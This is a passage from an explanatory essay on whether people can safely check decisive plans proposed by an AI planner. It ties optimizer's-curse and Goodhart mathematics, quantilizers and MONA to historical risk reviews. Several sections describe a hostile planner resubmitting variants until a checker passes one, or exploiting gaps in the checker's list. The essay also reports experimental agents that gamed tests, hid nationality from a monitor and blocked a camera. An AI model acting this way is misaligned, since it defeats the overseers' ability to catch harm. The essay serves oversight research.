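The checker is equally accurate in every row. With 500 variants, all 200 harmful plans pass, along with the 720 harmless ones. If honest planners could also keep testing variants until one passed, checking would leave the harmful share at 20%, the same as among the proposals.

The assumption that verdicts on different variants are independent is probably the least realistic. A checker that understands a trick may recognise it in every variant. Suppose the checker rejects every variant in half of the hostile cases and passes 4% of variants in the other half. It still passes 2% of harmful variants on average, but 500 attempts raise the harmful share to only about 12%. If the checker always gave every variant of a plan the same verdict, further attempts would make no difference.

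The planner must also be able to predict the verdict without submitting anything. This is easy if it has a copy of an automated checker, but harder if the checker is a committee of people. If every attempt must go to the checker and each planner gets three, the harmful share is about 1.5%. Limiting attempts this way takes little effort. By contrast, to hold a planner with 500 private attempts to a 2% chance of success, a checker would have to pass only about one harmful variant in 25,000.

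### The plan with the best score

An honest planner can cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose the checker scores each plan, and each score is as likely to be too high as too low. The plan with the highest score is still likely to be overrated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper.

EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimate of each option's value has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. This average overestimate rises to about 2.0 with 30 options and about 3.2 with 1,000.

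The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart. The chance of choosing the best option rises from 73% to 98%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

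Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates by Bayesian methods, which move each one towards the typical value for options of that kind. If true values vary as much as the errors do, the right adjustment halves every estimate's distance from the average. This gives people realistic expectations, but if every estimate gets the same adjustment, the same plan still ranks first. The adjustment changes the choice only if some estimates are known to be less reliable than others.

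### How much an imperfect checker still helps

An inflated score doesn't mean that the search was useless. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculate the gain from best-of-N selection, which means producing N candidates and keeping the one that scores highest. They assume that true quality G and the checker's score P both follow bell curves with mean zero and standard deviation one, and that the correlation between them is ρ. Each candidate's quality can then be split into two parts:

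G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

Z is the part of quality that the score doesn't reflect. Since the choice depends only on the scores, Z still averages zero for the chosen candidate. That candidate's expected quality is therefore ρ times the expected highest score among the N candidates. The expected highest score is roughly √(2 ln N) when N is very large.

With 100 candidates, the highest score averages about 2.5. If ρ is 0.5, the chosen plan's quality averages about 1.25, half its score but still better than roughly nine candidates in ten. Selection also makes very bad plans rarer in this model. In simulations with 20,000 trials per setting, the average result stayed within 0.011 standard deviations of the formula.

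A poor checker wastes effort. In very large searches, it needs about N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect checker that has N, or N⁴ when ρ is 0.5. This approximation is too high for small searches. When the perfect checker has ten candidates and ρ is 0.5, the exact formula gives just under 600, rather than 10,000.

Real errors often have patterns that a search can find, which makes the formula unreliable. Reddy M and Karmakar tested this with short programs built from six arithmetic operations. A program's true quality was the share of eight test cases it got right. The imperfect checker was a simple statistical model that judged programs without running them, using their length and which operations appeared, alone or in pairs. With a single candidate, average quality was 0.079. Running 2,048 candidates and choosing the best raised it to 0.831. When the imperfect checker chose, quality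 peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104, although the checker's scores kept rising.

The decline did not appear in a larger version with about ten billion possible programs. Results there levelled off with a weak checker but kept improving with a stronger one up to 4,096 candidates, the most that Reddy M and Karmakar tried. More searching can make the outcome worse, but it doesn't have to, and a better checker seems to allow more searching before that happens.

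They also looked for overrated programs among attempts by a language model that nobody had told to deceive. For each problem, they found which of 32 attempts an AI judge overrated most. On average, the judge scored these programs 0.53 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. They identified the programs by comparing the judge's scores with test results, so the figure measures the judge's largest errors, and the judge would not necessarily have picked those programs. Still, the result supports their view that selection can produce convincing failures without a deceptive author.

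Their remedy is to keep testing the candidates that the checker rates highest and to retrain it on the results. In the larger experiment, searching against a fixed checker ended with programs that it overrated by about 0.26 to 0.28. With regular retraining, the gap fell to between zero and 0.04, even when the search was deliberately directed toward kinds of program that nobody had tested yet. This is encouraging for software, where a test takes almost no effort. A checker of decisive plans would have to be trained on small trials or other plans, because the plans it rates highest can't be carried out just to test its ratings.

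### When rare errors are enormous

Whether choosing plans by their score helps at all can depend on the checker's rarest mistakes. Suppose plan quality and the checker's errors follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of one. A plan that scores 10 has an expected quality of 5, because quality and error contribute equally to the score on average.

Now suppose that one plan in 1,000 has a feature that makes the checker overrate it by 10 or more. Only about one plan in 10²³ truly deserves a 10, so almost every plan that gets such a score will have been overrated, and its real quality will be little better than average.

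In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error, and ask what happens to V among candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t.

- If X is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that the chance of a huge error falls more slowly than any exponential curve, the average of V returns to what it was without selection as t rises. V must have a sufficiently lighter tail for this to happen.
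- If X has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without bound.

Both results assume that V and X are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. They tested some reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too, but Kwa and colleagues expect that errors in future systems could be heavy-tailed. Scores for chatbot answers are also weak evidence about how anyone would misjudge a plan for the whole world.

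If the chosen plan is only as good as the average proposal, the search wasted effort when that average is harmless, but the result is a catastrophe if Bensinger is right about what typical powerful plans do. The result could be even worse if the checker's errors are related to the plans' true value. When a checker overlooks a large side effect, the harm both makes the plan worse and increases the checker's error, so choosing the plan with the highest score could give a worse result than choosing at random.

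### Choosing from the top few per cent

One response is to leave the checker as it is and search less hard. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a "quantilizer" that does this. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If someone asks for lower cancer rates, a plan to kill the patients first by giving them another disease might score well, but people would hardly ever propose it, so a quantilizer would rarely choose it.

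The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let c(a) be the harm that action a would do, which can't be negative, and let C be the average harm from drawing an action directly from γ. A quantilizer picks an action in the top fraction with probability γ(a)/q, and any other action with probability zero. Its expected harm is therefore

Σ p(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = C/q.

Choosing at random from the top 10% of plans can multiply the expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. If one in a million ordinary proposals is catastrophic, at most one in 10,000 choices from the top 1% will be. This bound holds however badly the checker scores the plans. According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, nobody can give a stronger guarantee if they know only a limit on the average harm under γ.

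Best-of-N selection has a similar bound. An action can be selected only if it is among the N candidates, which has probability at most N · γ(a), so the expected harm is at most N · C. This bound grows with N, so it allows far more harm when a planner proposes the best of a billion ordinary plans than when it proposes the best of ten.

The guarantee is useful only if γ is already safe. If one proposal in five is harmful, choosing from the top 10% gives an upper bound of two harmful plans per choice, which rules out nothing because each choice selects only one plan. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the problem of how to set q, since lowering it will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors that quantilize.

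Repeated choices weaken the bound too. If a planner chooses from the top 10% at each of six steps, the allowed increase in harm can reach a factor of 10⁶. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but relies on a "cost independence" assumption. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

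The method is especially hard to use for finding a decisive plan. Suppose that one human proposal in a billion would work and be decisive. A planner that picks from the top 1% will almost never find it. One that picks from the top billionth might, but then the bound allows a billion times the usual harm.

### Rewarding only what people can foresee

Another way to limit the search is to change what training rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that lead to high reward, including when the reward comes several steps later. The system can therefore learn to take an early step that nobody understands if that step later produces a high score, even by spoiling the evaluation.

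Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose removing that credit in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each action, the system receives the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training ignores what actually happens afterwards. The system can still learn a strategy that takes several steps, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

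They tried this in three settings.

- *Writing tests and code.* A language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and better on a separate, thorough set.
- *Loan applications.* A model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its wording, for instance by describing the same finances more harshly, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never objected. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions, and it did about as well as anyone could without that information.
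- *Boxes and a camera.* A simulated agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. The MONA agent didn't.

The overseer didn't have to detect the cheating in any of these cases, but the approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the loan model made after reading the text, the hidden signals came back. They warn that using a prediction market to guide approval could cause the same failure. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the step without knowing why it would work.

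Heath's follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), gives some idea of how hard the approval is to supply. It used data the DeepMind team released for the camera game. Agents with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases. MONA agents with perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a trained model's estimate, the best agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so much of this failure may come from too little training. An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little opportunity to learn how to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that estimated approval is safe.

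Even when MONA works as intended, it can keep a system from learning good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. It would likewise miss a decisive plan that depends on something whose use people can't see, unless the planner could explain it to them first. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes could do only limited harm.

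MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, a model could write a program that contains the expected answers. A planner that delivers a complete plan in one document takes only one step, so MONA gives no protection against a misleading document. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable harm. People could follow that advice with a slow strategy if they could judge each stage before it began, but they couldn't follow it with a single pivotal act.

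## How well people have foreseen large side effects

People have sometimes had to decide whether to do something irreversible, and possibly disastrous, with little more than argument to guide them. How well they judged is some evidence of how well a human checker could judge a decisive plan. Such decisions involve two tasks: ruling out a catastrophe that somebody has already named, and finding harms that nobody has named. People have done the first task well in a few cases where they could rely on a firm physical limit. Their record on the second is more mixed and much harder to measure.

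### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that Hans Bethe estimated the chance as very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule it out. They tested the first bomb in July 1945 without that measurement. The following year, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602.

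They asked whether a patch of very hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy by radiation. The energy from fusion goes first to the nuclei, which pass some of it to electrons. When nuclei deflect the electrons, they give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated a "safety factor" at each temperature:

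safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

If the factor is above 1 at every temperature, hot air always cools and the burning cannot spread.

They could calculate the loss from well-understood physics, but they did not know the gain. They therefore replaced it with a deliberate overestimate:

1. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch, even at energies where electrical repulsion would usually keep them apart.
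2. They assumed that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy from the most productive of the likely reactions.
3. They assumed that this energy stays where the reaction releases it.

Even so, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and the safety factor fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). No bomb could come close to producing the necessary conditions. The hot region would have to be about 57 metres in radius, or the fragments of the reactions would carry too much energy out of it. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, while the first bomb fissioned about one kilogram. In a region that large, the X-rays would also collide with hot electrons and carry away still more energy.

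The physicists only had to show that the gain would stay below the loss, so they did not need to predict the size of the fireball, the weather or the exact rate of fusion. A mistake about the fusion rate could overturn their conclusion only if the true rate exceeded their overestimate by more than the safety factor. Ruling out a catastrophe can therefore take far less knowledge than predicting all the results of an action, which is the standard Yudkowsky sets when he says that people cannot work out "all" the results of a planner's actions.

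Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, and that some less simple kind of burning remained a distant possibility. In the 1950s, after people had already exploded many bombs, physicists at Oak Ridge confirmed the bound by measuring the fusion rates and finding them lower than the report had assumed.

The bound also covered only one kind of harm. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the report left out another reaction, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Nuclear tests roughly doubled the atmosphere's share of carbon-14 in the 1960s, and plants carried it into the food chain. This side effect was not a catastrophe, and the physicists had not set out to study it, but it was worldwide, and their correct proof that the air would not burn did not reveal it.

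### The error at Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15.

According to the usual explanation, which *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) repeats, the bomb's designers left lithium-7 out of their model. The fuel contained both lithium-6 and lithium-7. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, which takes part in fusion. Fast neutrons can make tritium from lithium-7 too, and this added greatly to the explosion.

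Bates and Chadwick (2024) call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. In *An Integral Experiment to Measure the Tritium Production from 7Li*, Wyman mentions that a Los Alamos colleague suggested in 1954 that lithium-7 might produce measurable amounts of tritium. This suggests that physicists were still unsure about the size of the effect in the year of the test, but it doesn't establish what the bomb's designers had assumed. The cause of the error is therefore disputed, although everyone agrees that the yield predicted as most probable was far too low.

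*Castle Bravo: Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the high yield was not a complete surprise and was not the main reason people were harmed. Before the test, the scientists in charge had asked the designers to estimate both the most probable yield and the largest possible one, which the designers thought could be as high as 15 megatons. The scientists used the most probable yield to plan how to protect equipment and the largest to plan how to protect people. Planning for the largest yield may have saved the lives of aircraft crews.

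The serious harm came from fallout, which the planners had modelled poorly. They expected most of the radioactive dust from a very large explosion to rise into the stratosphere and come down only after it had dispersed and lost much of its radioactivity. A test in 1952 seemed to support this, because searchers could account for only about 5% of the debris. Some of the staff doubted the theory, and the planners added safety margins. They allowed for 12 hours of fallout instead of 6, counted particles as small as 70 micrometres instead of 100, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. But they still treated the source of dangerous fallout as a column 15 miles wide that ended at the base of the stratosphere.

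Ten minutes after the explosion, the top of the real cloud was 75 miles wide, and large particles were falling out of it. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was reaching islands 110 miles away. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout would have reached inhabited islands even if the bomb had performed as expected, because a 7-megaton test in the same series made a cloud 45 miles wide in ten minutes. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a Defense Department agency, so their defence of the people who ran the test deserves some caution, but this argument relies on cloud measurements.

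The planners' margins were generous, but they covered only errors in the quantities they were applied to. Doubling the estimated duration of the fallout helped little because the model left out the part of the cloud that produced most of the fallout. The planners had also treated the failure to find the missing debris from 1952 as evidence that the debris was harmless, though it was weak evidence for that.

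### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

Both LA-602 and the Bravo fallout forecast were the work of capable people who tried to err on the side of caution. A checker who has to rely on such an argument should therefore ask how likely it is to be wrong. Ord and colleagues give a formula for including that chance. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

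P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | ¬A) · P(¬A).

A safety report can supply only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose it gives this as one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that a catastrophe would then have a probability of one in 1,000. The formula gives

P(X) ≈ 0.000000001 + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001.

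The real risk is about one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Ord and colleagues divide such mistakes into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The model may leave out something that matters, which is how they classify Bravo. The calculation may contain an error, like the mix-up of metric and imperial units that destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999. If the chance of a bad theory is one in 1,000, and the chances of a bad model and a bad calculation are one in 100 each, the probability that the argument is sound is 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97.9%.

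Real error rates are hard to find. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite hospital studies that imply mistakes in 1–2% of drug doses. Neither figure comes from risk assessments, but they make it hard to believe that a long technical argument has only a one in a billion chance of being flawed.

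### The collider safety reviews

Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. They worried that it would create tiny black holes that would swallow the planet, or strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter.

The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) answers these fears mainly by pointing out that cosmic rays, some with more energy than the collider can produce, have been hitting the Earth, the Sun and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. The earlier *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which assessed an American accelerator, similarly relies on the survival of the Moon as well as on theory.

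This kind of argument has a flaw. Even if planets were often destroyed, anyone still able to ask about it would live on one of the survivors, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Ord and colleagues report that experts overlooked this problem until Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed it, when the American accelerator had been running for five years. After correcting for it, Tegmark and Bostrom still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held even though the argument was flawed, as with Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem.

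Another analysis for that accelerator used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing, which is more than a million times the risk it reported.

The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the LHC would not be dangerous, each needed only if the previous ones fail. Black holes should decay almost at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, so the Earth would already have stopped and trapped those made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. If they were stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

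Several arguments give much more protection than one if they fail independently. Three independent arguments that each have a one in 100 chance of failing will all fail only once in a million cases. But if there is also a one in 1,000 chance that a shared mistake ruins all three, the chance that all three fail is about one in 1,000.

Ord and colleagues then asked how reliable the argument for the LHC's safety had to be. The destruction of the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of catastrophe must be no higher than 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had shown it to be that low, and that the safety report should not be treated as final.

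Their case depends heavily on P(X | ¬A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, and they admit that nobody has much idea of its value. If someone found an algebra mistake in the black-hole paper, black holes would probably still be harmless, because there was never much reason to think them dangerous. A physicist could reasonably put the figure far below 0.15%. The formula is therefore more useful for locating the risk than for measuring it. It does show that extremely low estimates are uninformative. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument has even a one in a billion chance of being wrong, it makes no practical difference whether such an estimate is 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

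### Insects released against weeds

In all these cases, somebody had named the catastrophe in advance. Biological weed control gives better evidence of how well people find harms that nobody has named. When a foreign plant becomes a pest, governments sometimes release one of its natural enemies, usually an insect. The insects breed and spread on their own, so people usually can't undo a release once the insects are established.

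Before releasing an insect to control a weed, researchers test whether the insect will feed and develop on other plants. They start with close relatives of the weed and then test more distant ones, because specialised insects tend to eat closely related plants. Two reviews compare the outcomes of releases with what people knew beforehand.

Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, graded the harm to non-target plants on a five-step scale from "minimal" to "massive". The middle step, "moderate", is the first at which a plant's population suffers. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, also searched theses and unpublished reports, and asked whether the attacks on non-target plants were predictable.

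| | Suckling and Sforza | Hinz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Species released as control agents | 512, up to 2012 | 457, up to 2008 |
| Known to have attacked other plants | 43 (8.4%) | 60 (13.1%) |
| Known or thought likely to harm a plant population | 4 (0.8%) | 2 (0.4%), not counting a moth that spread from another region |

Serious harm therefore seems rare, although the people who released these species could not foresee everything they would do. Hinz and colleagues divided the attacks into 132 cases. They judged that 70 were predictable from information available before the release, though in 21 of these the attack was more extensive than expected. The other 62 were not predictable, and in 58 of those nobody had tested the plant that the insect later attacked.

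Researchers had tested a plant and wrongly concluded that it was safe in only four cases. In one, people released moths from a different population than the one they had tested. In another, a beetle attacked sunflowers after pollen from its usual host had landed on them. Most of the surprises involved plants that researchers hadn't tested.

In 1995, Australia released a sap-sucking bug to control lantana, a flowering shrub. The bug also attacked fiddlewood, a popular garden tree that nobody had tested it on. When researchers later surveyed Mexico, where the bug comes from, more thoroughly, they found small numbers of it on fiddlewood there. They could have found this before the release if they had looked more carefully.

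Sometimes people foresaw the harm, or easily could have, but did not think it mattered. The thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus*, released in North America in the 1960s, now threatens native thistles. European records already showed that it lived on several kinds of thistle, but testers tried it on only one native species of the genus most at risk. Officials wanted to protect crops, so a better prediction would not have stopped the release. As in Wentworth's refrigerator problem, but on a larger scale, a checker can know what a plan will do and still have the wrong test for whether the result is tolerable.

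The share of releases that led to attacks on other plants fell from 14.8% before 1960 to 5.3% between 1991 and 2008. Hinz and colleagues think better testing, stricter rules or both may explain the drop. People learned from earlier releases which plants they should have tested. They could apply that lesson because a bad release damaged some thistles or cacti but did not prevent later attempts.

The true rates of harm are probably higher than the recorded ones, because few countries look for damage systematically. In New Zealand, where the search has probably been most thorough, eight of the 50 released species (16%) are known to have attacked other plants. But researchers have systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50, and adjusting for this raises the share to 24%. Suckling and Sforza think it unlikely that many cases of severe harm have gone unnoticed, which is plausible for damage to well-known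 plants.

It is less plausible for indirect effects, which both reviews leave out of their main figures. Flies released against knapweed became food for deer mice, and the number of mice rose. Beetles released against saltcedar removed trees in which the endangered southwestern willow flycatcher nests, and the United States stopped people from moving the beetles between states. Elsewhere, new weeds replaced the old ones. Suckling and Sforza found only four indirect cases that they could grade as moderate or worse, and considered two of them hypothetical. They also note that in at least a few cases nobody had predicted the ecological changes before the release. The 0.8% figure covers only the harm insects do by eating plants, which is the kind the tests are designed to detect.

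More caution would probably also have blocked useful releases. In *Successes We May Not Have Had*, Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues studied five successful American releases of biological weed control agents and found that the tests had generally predicted the risk to other plants accurately or overestimated it. They concluded that regulators would probably approve none of the five today. A checker of decisive plans could likewise reject plans that would have succeeded.

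### Impact statements and forecasts

For more ordinary projects, such as mines, dams and factories, many governments require developers to predict the environmental effects before building. Ralf Buckley (1991) compared numerical predictions in Australian impact statements with later measurements. The average accuracy was 44%, where 100% would be an exact match. It was 33% when the impact turned out worse than predicted and 53% when it turned out no worse. The predictions were about familiar kinds of project, and the developers had chosen what to measure. An audit like this also can't count effects that the impact statements never mentioned, so it probably overstates people's foresight.

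Forecasting competitions give more precise scores. They often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported scores of 0.081 for "superforecasters", people with outstanding records, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model it had tested. It projected that models would match superforecasters around late 2026. Future checkers may therefore forecast better than people do now.

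But most of these questions are about whether something will happen, while a checker needs to know what a plan would change. Suppose forecasters correctly predict that many people will die in 3% of the storms for which a government orders an evacuation, and in only 0.1% of other storms. Governments order evacuations when storms are dangerous, so the difference doesn't show that evacuations kill people. Statisticians distinguish P(deaths | evacuation), the probability of deaths when people observe an evacuation, from P(deaths | do(evacuation)), the probability when someone orders one regardless of the weather. A forecaster can estimate the first very well without knowing much about the second.

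Forecasts of a plan's effects are also hard to score, because people can see what happens with the plan or what happens without it, but not both. Experiments can solve this by giving a treatment to some people and not to others, but nobody can do that with a plan for the whole world.

Where researchers have run such experiments, they can test how well people and AI systems predict the effects of an intervention.

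- *Exercise.* Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) tried 54 programmes to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.
- *Survey experiments.* Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 experiments on how messages and other treatments change people's answers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects.
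- *AI research.* Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) asked which of two research ideas would score higher on a set of benchmarks. Experts in language processing were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. A version of GPT-4.1 trained for the task was right 64.4% of the time on the same questions.

AI systems can evidently predict some effects better than experts can, and the systems in these studies are far weaker than those of late 2026. But in each study, researchers had already chosen an outcome to predict that they could measure fairly soon. Nobody had to predict what else the exercise programme or the message might do. High scores on such tasks would be good evidence that a checker can tell whether a plan will work, but much weaker evidence that it can find the plan's side effects.

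### Applying the record to decisive plans

LA-602 is the most encouraging case for someone who hopes to check a decisive plan. If the plan is to destroy the world's graphics processors with tiny machines, a checker might similarly be able to put a limit on the possible harm without knowing where every machine went, for instance by showing that the machines can't release enough heat to start fires. But the argument about the air worked because energy can't appear from nowhere and physicists understood how it escapes. No comparable law limits how a government with nuclear weapons will respond to the sudden loss of its computers.

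The weed researchers had no such law either, but they had a good rule for deciding which plants to put on their list. In 76% of the cases that Hinz and colleagues studied, the insect attacked plants in the same family as the weed, so botanists can find most of the plants at risk by looking within that family. Nobody has a similar classification for the consequences of a new technology or a change in the balance of power, so someone checking a decisive plan would have much less reason to think their list was nearly complete.

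A decisive plan also has less precedent. The collider physicists could point to billions of years of cosmic rays, and the weed researchers to hundreds of earlier releases. But few people have ever permanently changed the world's strategic situation, and those who did weren't using technology that only an AI understood. If the plan consists of familiar steps, some past experience would still apply to each one.

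The largest difference is that nobody in these cases was trying to mislead the checker about the danger. An insect doesn't choose which plants people test it on, but a hostile planner who knew the list of tests could look for a harm that wasn't on it. The 58 untested plants suggest that such gaps are common even when careful people write the list. Because the planner needs only one gap, a low average rate of unforeseen harm would offer little reassurance.

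The formula of Ord and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose an honest planner's safety argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and one flawed argument in ten hides a catastrophe. The risk from flawed arguments is then 1%, which is far too high for a particle accelerator but well below the 50% that Yudkowsky says he would accept. If the planner is hostile, the flaw is deliberate, and the chance that it hides a catastrophe, P(X | ¬A), may be close to 1. The chance of a flaw also rises with every version that the planner can test in private.

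A checker could accept only plans whose worst outcomes it can rule out with a simple physical bound. This rule would be sensible for machines that might spread or overheat, because the checker could verify the bound without trusting the planner. But it would also reject any plan whose greatest danger is how people react, which may include most plans for stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

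## Reviewing plans with the help of other AI systems

A hostile planner can choose a harm that the checker's list leaves out, so people might use a second AI to search for harms they wouldn't think of. They would still make the decision, but they would only have to confirm a flaw instead of finding it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gives the example of an AI that writes a large program. A person reading the program will probably overlook some of its bugs. If another AI points to a faulty line and an input that makes it fail, the person can check whether the complaint is right.

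Leike reports a modest effect of this kind for summaries of texts. People who also saw a language model's critique found more flaws than people who saw only the summary. The experimenters had planted a subtle error in some summaries. Planting errors is a useful way to test assistance on hard tasks, because the experimenters know about at least one flaw even if nobody could find them all.

Leike extends the idea to harder work by sorting tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks without help. They can judge level-two tasks with an assistant that has learned only level-one tasks, and so on. He says the difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant, since an AI might recognise that a task is above the level people can check and then do whatever it likes. He also suspects that human institutions do worse at the higher levels. For example, he doubts that anyone has a good system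 for telling which economic policies are good. Much of a decisive plan would raise questions of that sort.

### A supervisor that shares the planner's knowledge

Christiano has described a simple version of this arrangement, in which a "supervisor" AI helps people judge which of a planner's proposals are risky.

1. The planner proposes a plan.
2. A person asks the supervisor about its effects. For example, the person might ask what will happen to the temperature in a room if someone turns on a machine. The supervisor might answer that there is a 30% chance it will fall and a 70% chance it will stay the same.
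3. The person rates the plan, and training makes the planner more likely to propose plans that get high ratings.
4. The person also rates the supervisor's answers, after questioning it and comparing them with other possible answers. These ratings train the supervisor.

The planner and the supervisor are two outputs of one neural network and learn from the same data. If the planner runs an experiment, the supervisor gets the result too. Christiano usually imagines that people rate a plan before seeing what it leads to, as in MONA.

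Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture objected to Christiano that a supervisor might be good at judging plans that run for a day, but the planner could then acquire the ability to plan years ahead. It could propose something whose harm appears much later, and the supervisor would approve it. Christiano asked how the planner could have acquired this ability without the supervisor acquiring it too, since the supervisor had access to whatever the planner learned from.

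This is a good answer about ability, since the shared network must contain whatever knowledge the planner uses. But the supervisor may not use that knowledge in its answers. Christiano says his work focuses on this case, where the planner implicitly understands a consequence of the plan but the supervisor doesn't report it.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study the problem by imagining a vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's many devices. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the forecast video and judge whether the outcome seems good, and the AI searches for actions whose forecasts they will like.

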